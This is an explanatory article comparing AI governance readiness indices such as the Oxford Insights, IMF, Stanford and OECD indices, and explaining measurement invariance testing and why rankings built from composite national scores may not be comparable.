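# Comparing countries by AI governance readiness indices: do the rankings measure the same thing everywhere?

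## What the indices measure and what a ranking claims

AI governance readiness indices score countries on their capacity to make, apply and enforce policy on artificial intelligence (AI), as each publisher understands that capacity. Consultancies, universities, think tanks and international organisations publish them, often yearly and usually with a table ranking countries from best to worst. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counts policymakers, journalists, think tanks and consulting firms among the users of its *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, which covers 174 countries, and newspapers report climbs of a few places.

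All of these are composite indices, meaning that each combines many indicators into one score. An indicator is a single measured item, such as the number of internet users per hundred people or the existence of a national AI strategy. Compilers usually group the indicators into pillars, average each pillar into a sub-score, and then average the pillars into a total. The construct is what they want the total to capture, whether they call it readiness, preparedness or responsible AI. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the compiler has to choose observable things, such as the number of broadband lines, to stand in for it. In 2008 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and its co-authors advised compilers to begin from a coherent theoretical structure. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the paper behind Stanford University's index, takes up this advice. Publishers still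 use different structures, and a publisher may change its own from one edition of its index to the next.

### The main indices

Some indices mainly score capacity, meaning the networks, skills, money and research that a country needs to build or use AI. The IMF's index measures how ready an economy is to adopt AI, and the IMF deliberately leaves out who leads in invention. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares how active the AI sectors of 36 countries are, using figures for papers, patents, models, investment and job postings. Its policy pillar has only three indicators: whether a national strategy exists, how much AI legislation has passed, and how often AI comes up in legislative proceedings. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI plans to update the tool by the end of 2026, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The Swiss business school IMD published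 its *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026) on 11 November 2026 to succeed its World Digital Competitiveness Ranking. The new ranking covers 70 economies and also mostly measures capacity, though governance is one of its five factors.

Two other indices score governance. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, published the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI in July 2026, under the headline *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. It assesses how far 135 countries have turned commitments on human rights and AI into laws, institutions and practice. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy and research group, grades countries on twelve questions about their AI policies and sorts them into tiers.

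The rest mix the two. The widest is the Government AI Readiness Index 2025, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote for the British firm Oxford Insights. It covers 195 countries, with 69 indicators in six pillars: AI infrastructure, development and diffusion, public sector adoption, policy capacity, governance and resilience. In late October 2026 Oxford Insights still listed it as the current edition. Puerta Pereira, in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, sorted nine indices by focus and put the Oxford index among those on development and adoption. That fit the 2024 edition, which measured how ready governments were to implement AI in public services. For 2025 Oxford Insights changed the index to measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public, and gave regulation and the management of harms their own pillars, so it now belongs in the mixed group.

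The OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) released on 19 February 2026, follows the five recommendations to governments in the OECD's AI principles. These range from investment in research to international co-operation, so the index also covers a mixture of topics, but it stays close to AI policy. The OECD says the index does not measure overall AI readiness.

In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), based in Beijing, scored 40 countries on four pillars, one of which is the level of AI development. Their principle that governance should match development is sensible, but averaging the pillars hides mismatches between the two. A country with strong rules and little AI can get the same total as one with weak rules and much AI. The report does identify mismatches further down, classing France, South Korea and Canada as "Governance Overachievers"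 and Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as "Governance Shortfallers".

| Index | Publisher or authors | Latest edition | Countries | Make-up | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Iida and colleagues, Oxford Insights | 2025, corrected January 2026 | 195 | 6 pillars, 69 indicators | Both |
| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 2023 scores, revised December 2024 | 174 | 4 pillars | Capacity |
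| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | Second, July 2026 | 135 | 3 pillars, 5 dimensions | Governance |
| AGILE Index | Zeng and colleagues | 2025 | 40 | 4 pillars, 43 indicators | Both |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford HAI | Update due by end of 2026 | 36 | 8 pillars, 42 indicators | Capacity |
| OECD.AI Index | OECD | February 2026 | OECD members | 5 components, 28 indicators | Both, mainly AI policy |
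| AI and Democratic Values Index | CAIDP | 2025 | 80 | 12 questions | Governance |
| World Digital and AI Ranking | IMD | November 2026 | 70 | 5 factors, 88 criteria | Capacity, one factor on governance |

New indices keep appearing. In July 2026 a Chinese research centre released a global AI governance index at the World AI Conference that ranked the United States first and China second, as China Daily reported in *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). In September the World Innovation, Technology & Services Alliance (WITSA), an industry body, scored 105 economies on seven pillars. It chose not to publish an overall ranking, according to its *No Economy Is Strong Across All Seven Pillars of AI Development* (2026), but it gives each economy a composite score from 0 to 100, so readers can still rank them.

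A country's rank depends heavily on what the index measures. Kyrgyzstan scores 51.64 on the Global Center's Global Index on Responsible AI, second in Asia behind Japan and ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China. Oxford Insights ranks Kyrgyzstan 119th in the world and those three countries fifth, seventh and eighth, respectively. Oxford Insights counts infrastructure and industry, which the Global Center does not, but this cannot fully explain the gap, because on the Oxford governance pillar alone Kyrgyzstan scores 30.98 and China 91.14. The two organisations also define governance differently. The Global Center looks for rules that protect people's rights and evidence that the government applies them, while the Oxford Insights index, by Iida and colleagues, also gives credit for governance principles and an adaptive regulatory environment. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but the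 two do not measure the same quantity.

### What goes into a score

Compilers draw on four kinds of input. The first is statistics, such as broadband subscriptions, tariff rates or education spending, from official sources and from private and academic databases. Such counts make up most of Stanford's tool. The second is perception data, which surveys produce by turning the opinions of executives, experts or citizens into numbers. IMD's *The detailed methodology behind the ranking* (2026) gives a survey of executives one third of the weight and hard data the other two thirds.

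For a document-coded indicator, a researcher reads laws, strategies and official websites and assigns a score. CAIDP gives 1 point for a yes, 0.5 for a partial yes and 0 for a no, for a maximum of 12. The Global Center hired one local expert in each of the 135 countries it covers to gather the evidence.

The last kind is other indices. A compiler who uses a finished score as an input also takes on the choices someone else made in building it. This practice is common and easy to overlook. The 2024 edition of the Oxford index included "regulatory quality" and "government effectiveness", which are also the names of World Bank governance indicators. The IMF uses a human capital index from the United Nations, a frontier technology index from the UN's trade body and a postal reliability index from the Universal Postal Union. It classes the human capital index as hard data and the postal index as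 perceptions, so a reader cannot tell from these labels alone how much of the IMF's index is made of other indices.

The IMF's regulation and ethics pillar shows why the sorting matters. It has two entries, both of which the IMF labels as surveys of perceptions. One is an item from a World Economic Forum survey of business executives, on how well the country's legal framework adapts to digital business models. The other combines government effectiveness with voice and accountability, two broad scores that the World Bank builds from many outside surveys and expert ratings. Neither mentions AI, although the pillar's title suggests that it reflects what a country has done about AI, such as its laws, its regulators or perhaps a code of ethics. The IMF's links for the Forum item lead to data for 2017 to 2019, several years before chatbots made AI regulation a common concern of governments.

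If a country's parliament passed or repealed an AI act, its score on the regulation pillar would not change unless executives or the World Bank's sources also changed their general opinion of the government. The pillar makes up a quarter of the total score, because the IMF takes a simple average of four pillars. It also differs from the others in the kind of data it uses. Of the 29 entries in the IMF's full list, eighteen are statistics, ten are surveys of perceptions and one is expert judgement. Eight of the ten entries in the digital infrastructure pillar are statistics, but none of those in the regulation pillar are.

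The IMF says it wants to compare preparedness across all economies while the institutional requirements for AI are still uncertain, and general quality of government may well be a better guide to how a country will cope than a recent strategy document. This supports using the pillar as a forecast, but not as a record of AI regulation. Guite (2024), in *Responsible AI Readiness Index*, a set of slides for an IMF forum, objected that the pillar takes no account of existing regulations and laws.

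Readers have still taken the pillar to measure AI policy. In a March 2026 discussion of the IMF index, ICTworks, a website for people who use technology in development work, reported under this pillar that 48% of countries scored zero on national AI policies and that 49% lack ethical guidelines for AI. No indicator in the IMF's list could produce either number. Both match slides in which Guite, an Indian government economist, presented a separate index of 175 countries, but in those slides 49% is roughly the share of countries that *have* ethical frameworks.

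### Four readings of one table

When a table ranks country A above country B, a reader may conclude that A is ahead of B, that A is far ahead, that A has improved since the last edition, or that B should copy A. Each of these claims requires the scale to have different properties.

To rank country A above country B, only their order has to be right, but that still requires two things. First, equally ready countries must get the same expected score whatever their language, income or political system, a property that statisticians call measurement invariance and can test for. Second, the gap between the two countries must exceed the error in their scores. There is room for doubt about both. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported the IMF's results with India 72nd of 174 and China 31st, and with Singapore on 0.80, Denmark on 0.78 and the United States on 0.77. Only hundredths of a point separate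 these leaders, and the IMF had written that the index should guide improvement "rather than being used for ranking purposes", because so much of it is opinion.

China's place in the Oxford table is the more serious case. Iida and colleagues rank it eighth but say this probably understates its capabilities, because outsiders see little of what its government does and cannot get deployment data. On public sector adoption, China scores 49.02 points and Bangladesh 82.78. Bangladesh may really be that far ahead in government use of AI and online services, but it seems at least as likely that part of the gap reflects how much of a government's activity a researcher in another country can find. If so, the same level of readiness earns different scores in Beijing and Dhaka.

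The claim that A is *far* above B also requires a point to represent the same difference everywhere on the scale. Ranks don't meet this requirement. In the Oxford table, the United States is first with 88.36 and France is second with 80.81, a gap of more than seven points, while less than three points separate Chile in 50th place from Peru in 60th. A minister who promises to climb ten places may therefore be promising very little or a great deal, depending on where the country starts.

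Scores are better than ranks here, though not by as much as one might hope. The IMF, like many compilers, rescales each indicator with the formula

(*x* − *x*min) / (*x*max − *x*min)

in which *x* is the country's raw value and the other terms are the lowest and highest values in the sample. Zero therefore means the lowest value that any country in the sample recorded, and 1 the highest. Take a survey item on which the marks run from 2 to 6. A country with a mark of 4 gets 0.50 and a country with 5 gets 0.75. Now add a new country with a mark of 1. The two old countries move to 0.60 and 0.80, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.20 although nothing has happened in either. A score of 0.80 is not twice the readiness of 0.40 on such a scale, and the size of a gap depends partly on who else is in the room.

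Regional averages require the same property and can lead to the same mistake. Iida and colleagues report that North America scores 81.51, 17 points above Western Europe in second place. Their North America consists of two countries, the United States and Canada.

To show that a country has improved, an index must use the same scale in both years. Between its 2024 and 2025 editions, Oxford Insights changed the question its index was meant to answer, went from three pillars to six and from 40 indicators to 69, and added countries. Iida and colleagues still report that China rose from 23rd to 8th, Spain from 31st to 13th and Jamaica from 122nd to 99th. Some of that improvement may be real. Jamaica, for example, published an AI strategy between the two editions. But the published ranks don't show how much of any rise is due to changes in the country and how much to the new method. Separating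 the two would require scoring both years by one method.

Oxford Insights also released its 2025 results with wrong scores and ranks in December 2025, and replaced them in January 2026. By then the press had reported the original ranks. *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (Context.ph, 2026) had the Philippines up seven places to 49th, and *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* (Digital Watch) had Kazakhstan up sixteen to 60th. The corrected table ranks them 43rd and 58th. If the Philippines rose seven places to reach 49th, it started at 56th, so 43rd would be a rise of thirteen, but the text of the corrected report still gives seven.

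IMD's 2026 ranking has the same difficulty. It uses fifteen sub-factors and 88 criteria, up from the nine and 61 described in its account of the previous edition's method. Because all sub-factors have equal weight, each now counts for about 6.7% of the total instead of 11.1%. Zeng and colleagues handled the problem more carefully. Their index grew from 14 countries to 40, so they compared ranks over time only among the original 14, and compared single indicators only where the definition had stayed the same. Even so, their most striking change, in which China and the United States swapped first and second place, depends on the judgement that lighter regulation is worse governance. They attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of a 2023 presidential order on safe AI.

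The last claim, that A is the model to copy, is about causes, which no scale can establish. It assumes that what A did raised its readiness, that the readiness led to something worth having, and that the same steps would work in B. A high score is weak evidence for any of this. Zeng and colleagues find that scores on their index tend to rise with GDP per head, so the top of the table is partly a list of rich countries, and B cannot copy their wealth the way it could copy a policy. A World Bank blog tried to adjust for this by using the IMF's data to look for "overperformers", countries more prepared than their level of economic sophistication would suggest. It named 24, including Denmark, Singapore and South Korea. That is a better shortlist than the top of the raw table because it takes economic sophistication into account, but it doesn't show which of Denmark's policies, if any, made it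 more prepared.

A government that copies a top-ranked country also accepts the index compiler's view of good policy. The IMF scores a country higher if its firms set wages individually, because it holds that flexible pay speeds the adoption of AI. In the same document, it concedes that centralised bargaining may help workers retrain and protect their rights. A government that decentralised wage bargaining to follow the index would gain a fraction of a point, but might lose an arrangement that was helping its workers adjust.

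## How measurement invariance is tested

Psychologists began developing tests of measurement invariance for questionnaires in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers in education, marketing, sociology and public administration have since adopted them. The tests require answers from many people in each country to several questions about the same construct. The survey scores used in readiness indices come from answers like these, and the algebra behind the tests shows how a ranking can be wrong even when every answer is honest.

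### The factor model

The usual model splits each answer into a part that comes from the construct and parts that come from elsewhere. For person *i* in group *g* answering item *j*,

y(ijg) = ν(jg) + λ(jg)·η(ig) + ε(ijg)

The groups are usually countries, but they can also be men and women, or two years of the same survey. The recorded answer, y, might be a 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The person's level of the construct, which statisticians call the factor, is η (eta). Researchers infer η from how people's answers to several items rise and fall together. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the answer rises when η rises by one unit. The intercept ν (nu) is the expected answer from a person whose η is zero. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affected the answer, such as a misread question or a bad mood, and the model assumes it averages zero.

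Over a whole country the errors cancel, so the average answer to an item is ν plus λ times the country's average η. But ν and λ may differ between countries, and then the averages mislead. Suppose the average η is 2 in country A and 1.5 in country B. On one item, marked out of 100, the loading λ is 10 in both countries, but the intercept ν is 40 in A and 50 in B, perhaps because people in B are more inclined to agree with any statement. The average answer is 40 + 10 × 2 = 60 in A and 50 + 10 × 1.5 = 65 in B. B comes out five points ahead, though with equal intercepts it would be five points behind. A larger sample would not help, because the extra ten points are in every answer from B.

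Nobody could find the fault from this item alone, because B would also average 65 with an intercept of 40 and an η of 2.5. For the same reason, this method cannot test a single survey question, such as the executives' item in the IMF's regulation pillar.

A test becomes possible with several items. If both countries have three items like the one above, and only the third has the higher intercept in B, A's averages are 60, 60 and 60, and B's are 55, 55 and 65. No single value of η for B can produce all three of its averages with A's intercepts, and the test detects this mismatch. If all three items have the higher intercept in B, its averages are all 65, which an η of 2.5 reproduces exactly. The two countries then pass the test, but B ranks ahead of A even though its true η is lower. The test can detect a bias that affects some items more than others but not one that raises all of them together,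 so passing it never proves that two countries' averages are comparable.

### Levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish three main levels of measurement invariance, each adding a condition to the one before. Configural invariance means that the same items go with the same factors in every country. If an item loads strongly on a factor in one country but not at all in another, the two national scores summarise different things and there is little point in comparing them.

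Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. One unit of η moves an answer by the same number of points everywhere, so researchers can compare how strongly the construct is related to other things, such as age or pay. They still can't compare averages. Celsius and kelvin thermometers have the same unit and different zeros, so a rise of five degrees means the same on both, but 20 on the Celsius thermometer is warmer than 290 on the kelvin one.

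Scalar invariance, the level needed for rankings, also requires equal intercepts across countries. The difference between two countries' average answers to an item then equals λ times the difference between their averages on η, so within the model only a real difference in the construct can produce it.

A fourth level, strict invariance, requires the error to have the same variance in every country, and researchers often leave it out. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) found in *Does strict invariance matter* that, for rating scales, scalar invariance is enough to compare the averages of η that the model estimates, but comparing the raw averages of people's answers also requires strict invariance. An organisation that compares countries by averaging its respondents' marks therefore needs strict invariance.

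| Level | Equal in all countries | What researchers may compare | Usual limit on the loss of fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the factor | Whether the construct has the same structure | None (the model itself must fit) |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships with other variables | CFI −0.01, RMSEA +0.015, SRMR +0.03 |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Estimated averages, and so ranks | CFI −0.01, RMSEA +0.015, SRMR +0.01 |
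| Strict | Also the error variances | Raw averages of rating-scale answers | As for scalar |

### Deciding whether the model fits

The standard method, multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis, fits the model to all countries at once. The analyst first lets every country have its own loadings and intercepts, then forces the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts as well. Each restriction worsens the fit, and the analyst has to decide how much worse is acceptable.

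A chi-square test shows whether a model's misfit is statistically significant, but in samples of many thousands it rejects models over trivial differences. Most researchers therefore look at fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) both measure misfit, so lower is better. By common convention, a model fits well if CFI is above 0.95, RMSEA below 0.06 and SRMR below 0.08. To compare one level of invariance with the next, analysts check the change in each index against the limits in the table.

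These limits are less firm than they look. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, an article from the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg, notes that the most popular ones come from simulations with only two groups. Later simulations with many groups led other methodologists to recommend looser limits for the metric step (a fall of 0.02 in CFI and a rise of 0.03 in RMSEA), but not for the scalar step. A fall in CFI of 0.009 passes and one of 0.011 fails, but neither figure can be converted into the number of places a country might move in the ranking.

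The analyst's choices can also affect the result. Because η has no natural unit or zero, the analyst has to set them, usually by fixing the loading of one "marker" item at 1 in every country. This assumes that the marker is invariant, and if it isn't, items that are invariant will appear not to be. Mikkelsen, Schuster and Meyer-Sahling, in *A Cross-Cultural Basis for Public Service*, avoided relying on a single marker by requiring the loadings to average 1 instead.

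With three items, the model has six quantities to estimate (three loadings and three error variances) and six variances and covariances to match. It always fits perfectly before any restrictions are added, so the fit indices provide no check at the configural level.

### Methods for many countries

Scalar invariance rarely holds across more than a handful of countries, and finding out why it fails is laborious. Comparing a single loading across every pair of 35 countries takes 35 × 34 / 2 = 595 comparisons (Immekus, 2021, *Multigroup CFA and Alignment Approaches for Testing Measurement Invariance*). Researchers have developed three ways around this problem.

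Partial invariance is the oldest remedy when full invariance fails. The analyst keeps the equality constraints on items that work similarly across countries and lets the others vary. Usually at least two items per factor, or at least half of them, must stay equal. Immekus used data on 237,241 fifteen-year-olds in 35 OECD countries, who had rated five statements about anxiety over schoolwork. Treating boys and girls in each country as separate groups gave 70 groups. When the intercepts had to be equal, the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by 0.021, about twice the usual limit of 0.01. Immekus kept the intercepts equal for the two items that varied least, on worrying about poor grades and getting nervous when a task is too hard, and freed the other three. The comparison of all 70 groups therefore depended on two statements.

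Alignment, by contrast, needs no items to be exactly equal. It starts from the configural model, with the average of η set to 0 and its variance to 1 in every country. It then looks for the set of averages and variances that makes the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible. To do so it minimises a total loss, which adds up, over every item and every pair of countries, the difference in loadings and the difference in intercepts after passing each through the function

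f(x) = (x² + 0.01)^(1/4)

Larger samples get more weight. The loss function rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so one difference of 1 and three of 0 add up to a loss of about 1.95, while four differences of 0.25 add up to about 2.08. Alignment therefore produces solutions in which a few items differ a lot and most hardly differ. The aligned model fits exactly as well as the configural one, so its fit is not evidence that the averages are right.

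Researchers use two rules of thumb to judge whether the country averages from alignment can be trusted. The first is that no more than about a quarter of the loadings and intercepts should differ across countries, though some researchers set the limit at 20% and others at 29%. If more do, the analyst can simulate data from the estimates and check whether alignment recovers the country averages. The second rule is that the averages used in the simulation and those alignment recovers should have a correlation of at least 0.98.

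Approximate Bayesian invariance allows each country's loadings and intercepts to differ slightly from the average across countries. The analyst sets the expected size of these differences in advance with a prior distribution that has a mean of zero and a small variance. Early work suggested that a variance of 0.05 was harmless, but later simulations found that recovering the order of countries may require 0.005 to 0.01. A variance of 0.01 means that 95% of the differences lie within about 0.2 of zero. Analysts commonly check that the model's posterior predictive *p*-value, a measure of how well it reproduces the data, exceeds 0.05. The method works best when many small differences cancel each other out, whereas partial invariance and alignment suit a few large ones.

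With only a few items, nobody can tell which pattern is the true one, and the choice can decide the ranking. In the three-item example, if B's intercept is raised on two items, B averages 65, 65 and 55 against A's 60 on each. Because both faulty items show B ahead by 5 points, an analyst who keeps the majority equal will free the third item, the only sound one, and conclude that B is ahead with an η of 2.5. These methods can correct for a minority of bad items, but when most items are biased in the same direction, they will give a wrong answer that looks certain.

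### Three applications

*Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) reports the published test that comes closest to the subject of readiness. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can succeed at a task, here learning to use AI. Adults in 12 countries on six continents rated five statements, such as "I'm confident in my ability to understand how new AI technologies work", from 1 to 7. The comparison between countries used 13,796 of the 20,173 observations, leaving out 6,377 from extra Finnish samples.

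CFI was 0.989 with no restrictions, 0.988 with equal loadings and 0.979 with equal intercepts. The last fall, of 0.009, was just inside the limit of 0.01, and Oksanen and colleagues concluded that the scale has scalar invariance. RMSEA was 0.109 with no restrictions and 0.097 at the scalar level, well above the usual limit of 0.06. They accepted this fit by adopting a limit of 0.10, which other researchers had proposed for the metric step with many groups. Strict invariance failed, as CFI fell by a further 0.021. Within Finland, however, the scale met the strict level across five samples and again when the team surveyed the same workers a second time.

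The result gives fair support to comparing the averages of η that the model estimates, and less support to comparing raw totals, which range from 19.3 out of 35 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil. It also doesn't show whether the samples represent their countries. Oksanen and colleagues say that the samples from Brazil and South Africa, the two countries with the highest totals, leaned towards people with more education and better access to digital technology. If the people in a sample are more confident than their compatriots, the national average will be wrong even if the scale works perfectly.

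The second application concerns surveys of officials, which could supply evidence on how well governments work. In *Interpreting Survey Findings*, a chapter of a World Bank handbook, Lipinski, Meyer-Sahling and colleagues used answers from over 21,000 public servants in Albania, Bangladesh, Brazil, Chile, Estonia, Kosovo and Nepal. Respondents rated their direct superior on three statements about leadership, such as whether he or she sets a good example. The wording was identical in every country, and the team had tried out the questions in interviews with civil servants beforehand.

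Equal loadings held across all seven countries. Equal intercepts were borderline, because CFI fell by 0.008, within its limit, but SRMR rose by 0.018, above its limit of 0.01. When Lipinski and colleagues compared only countries with similar incomes, the evidence for scalar invariance was clear for Chile with Estonia and for Bangladesh with Nepal, but weak for Albania, Brazil and Kosovo. Grouping by region gave a clear result only for South Asia, which was again Bangladesh and Nepal. So the finding that similar countries are easier to compare depends on two pairs, and invariance is easier to meet across two countries than across seven. Within each country, scalar invariance held between men and women and between people with and without a university education.

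Lipinski and colleagues suggest that factual questions, such as whether an official had a performance evaluation last year, may be more comparable across countries than questions about values. They did not test this, but a study by Mikkelsen and colleagues provides some indirect support. Mikkelsen and colleagues surveyed 23,000 central government employees in ten countries about their motivation to serve the public, using 16 items on four dimensions. Some loadings were equal in eight of the countries, but the intercepts were not, so they concluded that surveys cannot be used to compare officials' average motivation between countries. The items on self-sacrifice were fairly stable across countries, while those on commitment to public values were among the least stable. Mikkelsen and colleagues find this plausible because public values differ between countries. Indices that ask people whether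 their country's AI rules are responsible or fair may have the same problem.

*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* uses the sixth round of the World Values Survey, in which 89,565 people in 60 countries rated from 1 to 10 how essential various things are to democracy. Three items are liberal: free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women. The other three are authoritarian: religious authorities interpret the laws, the army takes over from an incompetent government, and people obey their rulers.

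The authoritarian items failed at the configural level because their loadings differed between countries in both size and sign. The author argues that these items make up the construct by definition and so need not correlate, which would make the test unsuitable for them.

The liberal items did better, but they also failed the standard test, even after the author allowed the worst item's parameters to differ between countries. They failed the Bayesian test too, because the data fitted best with a prior variance of 0.1, the loosest the author tried and twice the most generous limit. Under alignment, between 37% and 55% of countries had deviating intercepts, depending on the item, which is far above the limit of a quarter. But in the simulation, the estimated national averages had correlations above 0.98 with the true ones. The author concludes that the aligned averages are safe to compare.

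That conclusion is too strong. The simulation treated the aligned estimates as true, generated artificial answers from them and checked whether alignment could recover the estimates. Success means that the estimates are stable if the method's assumptions about the deviations are right, but the simulation doesn't test those assumptions. The article also reports that the aligned averages correlate strongly with the simple averages of the answers and less strongly with the Bayesian averages, and that some countries' ranks differ considerably between methods.

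### Is the test necessary?

Scales fail at the scalar level so often that some researchers have concluded the test is at fault. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance* (2023) that much of the failure is an arithmetical effect of using answer scales with fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 10, a country with an average of 5.5 can have a standard deviation as high as 4.5, but a country with an average of 9.5 can't have one above about 2.1 because its answers must cluster near the top. Answers that vary little can't covary much, so that country's loadings and intercepts will differ from those of other countries even if everybody understands the questions in the same way. Welzel and colleagues would rather judge a measure by its nomological network, the correlations with other variables that theory predicts.

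The effect appears in data from 30 countries on an eight-question scale of belief that one's society is fair. In Serbia, Lebanon and Greece, most people agreed that the system was unfair, answers varied little, and the model fitted badly. Only the six countries with the most varied answers, among them the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia, reached an acceptable fit at the scalar level. Alignment moved Turkey, Serbia and Greece slightly above India, which had one of the highest raw averages. The raw averages correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's governance indicators, more strongly than the aligned averages did. Critics of the test take this as a sign that alignment removed real differences between societies.

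Two groups replied to Welzel and colleagues in the same journal. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, objected to the claim that the items define the construct of values. They also pointed out that correlations with outside variables cannot replace the invariance test, because comparing countries on those correlations already assumes that the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, agreed that narrow use of factor analysis can mislead when the data break its assumptions, but showed with simulations and survey data that a bias can itself create the expected correlations. For example, if people in richer countries give higher marks to every question, their scores will correlate with everything else that rises with wealth, and the bias will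 look like validity. Welzel and two co-authors answered in *Against the Mainstream* with a mathematical proof that differences between averages on a closed scale produce non-invariance.

The arithmetic is right, so a failed test does not prove that people in different countries understood the questions differently. The failure may only reflect that one country's answers cluster at one end of the scale. The averages may still not be comparable, though, and some failures have other causes. Mikkelsen and colleagues used an estimator designed for ordered answers, which reduces the problem at the ends of the scale, and still found unequal intercepts.

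A correlation of 0.60 with governance indicators is decent evidence that the fairness scale measures something real about countries. It is much weaker evidence that any two countries are in the right order, because it leaves 64% of the variance unexplained, and some of that may be bias. People in India, for example, rated their system as fair although the country's mobility, wellbeing and governance scores are low. They may really believe it is fair, or they may use the scale differently, and the correlation is consistent with either explanation. Nomological evidence therefore supports claims about relationships much better than it supports a ranking.

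Some psychometricians object more radically that meaningful comparison never required invariance. On their view, unequal intercepts only mean that the gap between two countries depends on the item, much as the effect of a drug depends on the patient. Doctors still report the average effect, so researchers can report the average gap over a fixed set of questions. Dropping the items that differ would change what the scale measures, and might remove what sets the countries apart. Under partial invariance, Poland and Germany may also be compared on one set of items and Poland and Austria on another, so the scores in a table of all three would no longer measure the same quantity.

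This is a strong objection to using partial invariance or alignment as an automatic repair, and to deleting questions because of a statistic. It works as a defence of rankings only if the compiler can explain why the chosen items, at their chosen weights, are the right ones to average. It would not help with the example of countries A and B, where B's extra ten points came from a tendency to agree rather than from the construct. Averaging more questions with the same fault would still put B ahead.

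Psychologists developed the test largely to make the selection of individual students and employees fair, so it treats any difference due to culture as error. Critics point out that this may hide the very differences that people who study culture want to find, which is a good reason for sociologists to use the test with care. But a table of national scores ranks named countries and encourages readers to reward or blame them. This is much closer to selecting job applicants than to studying culture, so the demand for fairness applies almost unchanged.

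The critics who deny that invariance is necessary propose treating disagreement between items as a further source of uncertainty and adding it to the sampling error. A ranking would then have margins wide enough to cover the results of several defensible methods. Sampling error alone would be far too small a margin for the World Values Survey data, because some countries changed places when the analyst applied a different method to the same answers.

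## Why the test does not carry over directly to national scores

An analyst learns how a survey question works in a country by comparing many people's answers to it with their answers to other questions, to see how they vary together. A published index gives each country only one score on each measure. Japan, for example, has one score for policy capacity and one for governance, and a single pair of scores is not enough to estimate how the two vary together within Japan.

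### More unknowns than numbers

To see what this does to the test, write the factor model for countries instead of people. The score of country *c* on indicator *j* is

x(jc) = ν(jc) + λ(jc)·η(c) + ε(jc)

Here η is the country's readiness, and the other symbols mean the same as before. An index with K indicators gives K numbers per country. Even if the error ε were always zero, the model would have K intercepts, K loadings and one level of readiness for each country, or 2K + 1 unknowns. The Government AI Readiness Index by Iida and colleagues has six pillars, so it gives six numbers for 13 unknowns. Using its 69 indicators instead would give 69 numbers for 139 unknowns.

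With too few numbers, very different explanations fit the data equally well. For public sector adoption, Bangladesh scores 82.78 and China scores 49.02. Suppose the loading is 10 in both countries. If both intercepts are zero, readiness is 8.28 in Bangladesh and 4.90 in China. If secrecy gives China an intercept of −40 while Bangladesh's stays at zero, China's readiness is 8.90, higher than Bangladesh's. Both explanations reproduce the published scores exactly. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more decimal places or more careful data collection would not solve it.

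Adding more countries would not help, because each one adds six pillar scores and 13 unknowns (six intercepts, six loadings and the country's level). The whole table has 1,170 scores and 2,535 unknowns. If every country had the same intercepts and loadings, there would be only 207 unknowns (12 shared ones and 195 levels), and the scores would be more than enough. But the test was supposed to check whether the intercepts and loadings are the same, and a compiler who averages pillar scores assumes they are without testing it.

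### Indicators that make up the construct

The factor model also assumes that the construct causes the indicators, which makes it a *reflective* model. A person's confidence about learning AI leads them to agree with several statements about it, so the answers should correlate. In a *formative* model, the indicators make up the construct by definition. For example, a pay rise and a university degree both add to social status, but neither comes from it, and people can have one without the other.

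Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures in Cross-National Surveys*, a set of slides on how surveys measure ideas about democracy, writes the formative model as

η = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where the *w*s are weights. In the simplest version, every weight is 1 and the construct is just the sum of its items.

Most AI indices look formative. Iida and colleagues call their framework normative, meaning that it lists what a government should think about in order to be ready for AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes an index whose indicators include the share of electricity from low-carbon sources. The compilers included this indicator because they consider clean power one of the conditions for responsible AI, but governing AI well does not lead a country to build dams or reactors.

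Psychologists testing a questionnaire want its items to correlate strongly, whereas Adeleke and colleagues want their indicators to correlate positively but not strongly. They described one indicator, on fairness and non-discrimination, as somewhat redundant because it correlated at 0.93 with the dimension it belongs to. Low-carbon energy and the rule of law correlate at only 0.14, and both stayed in the index. In the Oxford table, Nigeria scores 80.50 on policy capacity and 39.10 on AI infrastructure, while Switzerland scores 39.00 and 68.97. A factor model would treat these profiles as misfit, but if readiness is a checklist, the two countries have met different items on it. Poor fit in a factor analysis is therefore evidence against a model that the compilers never assumed.

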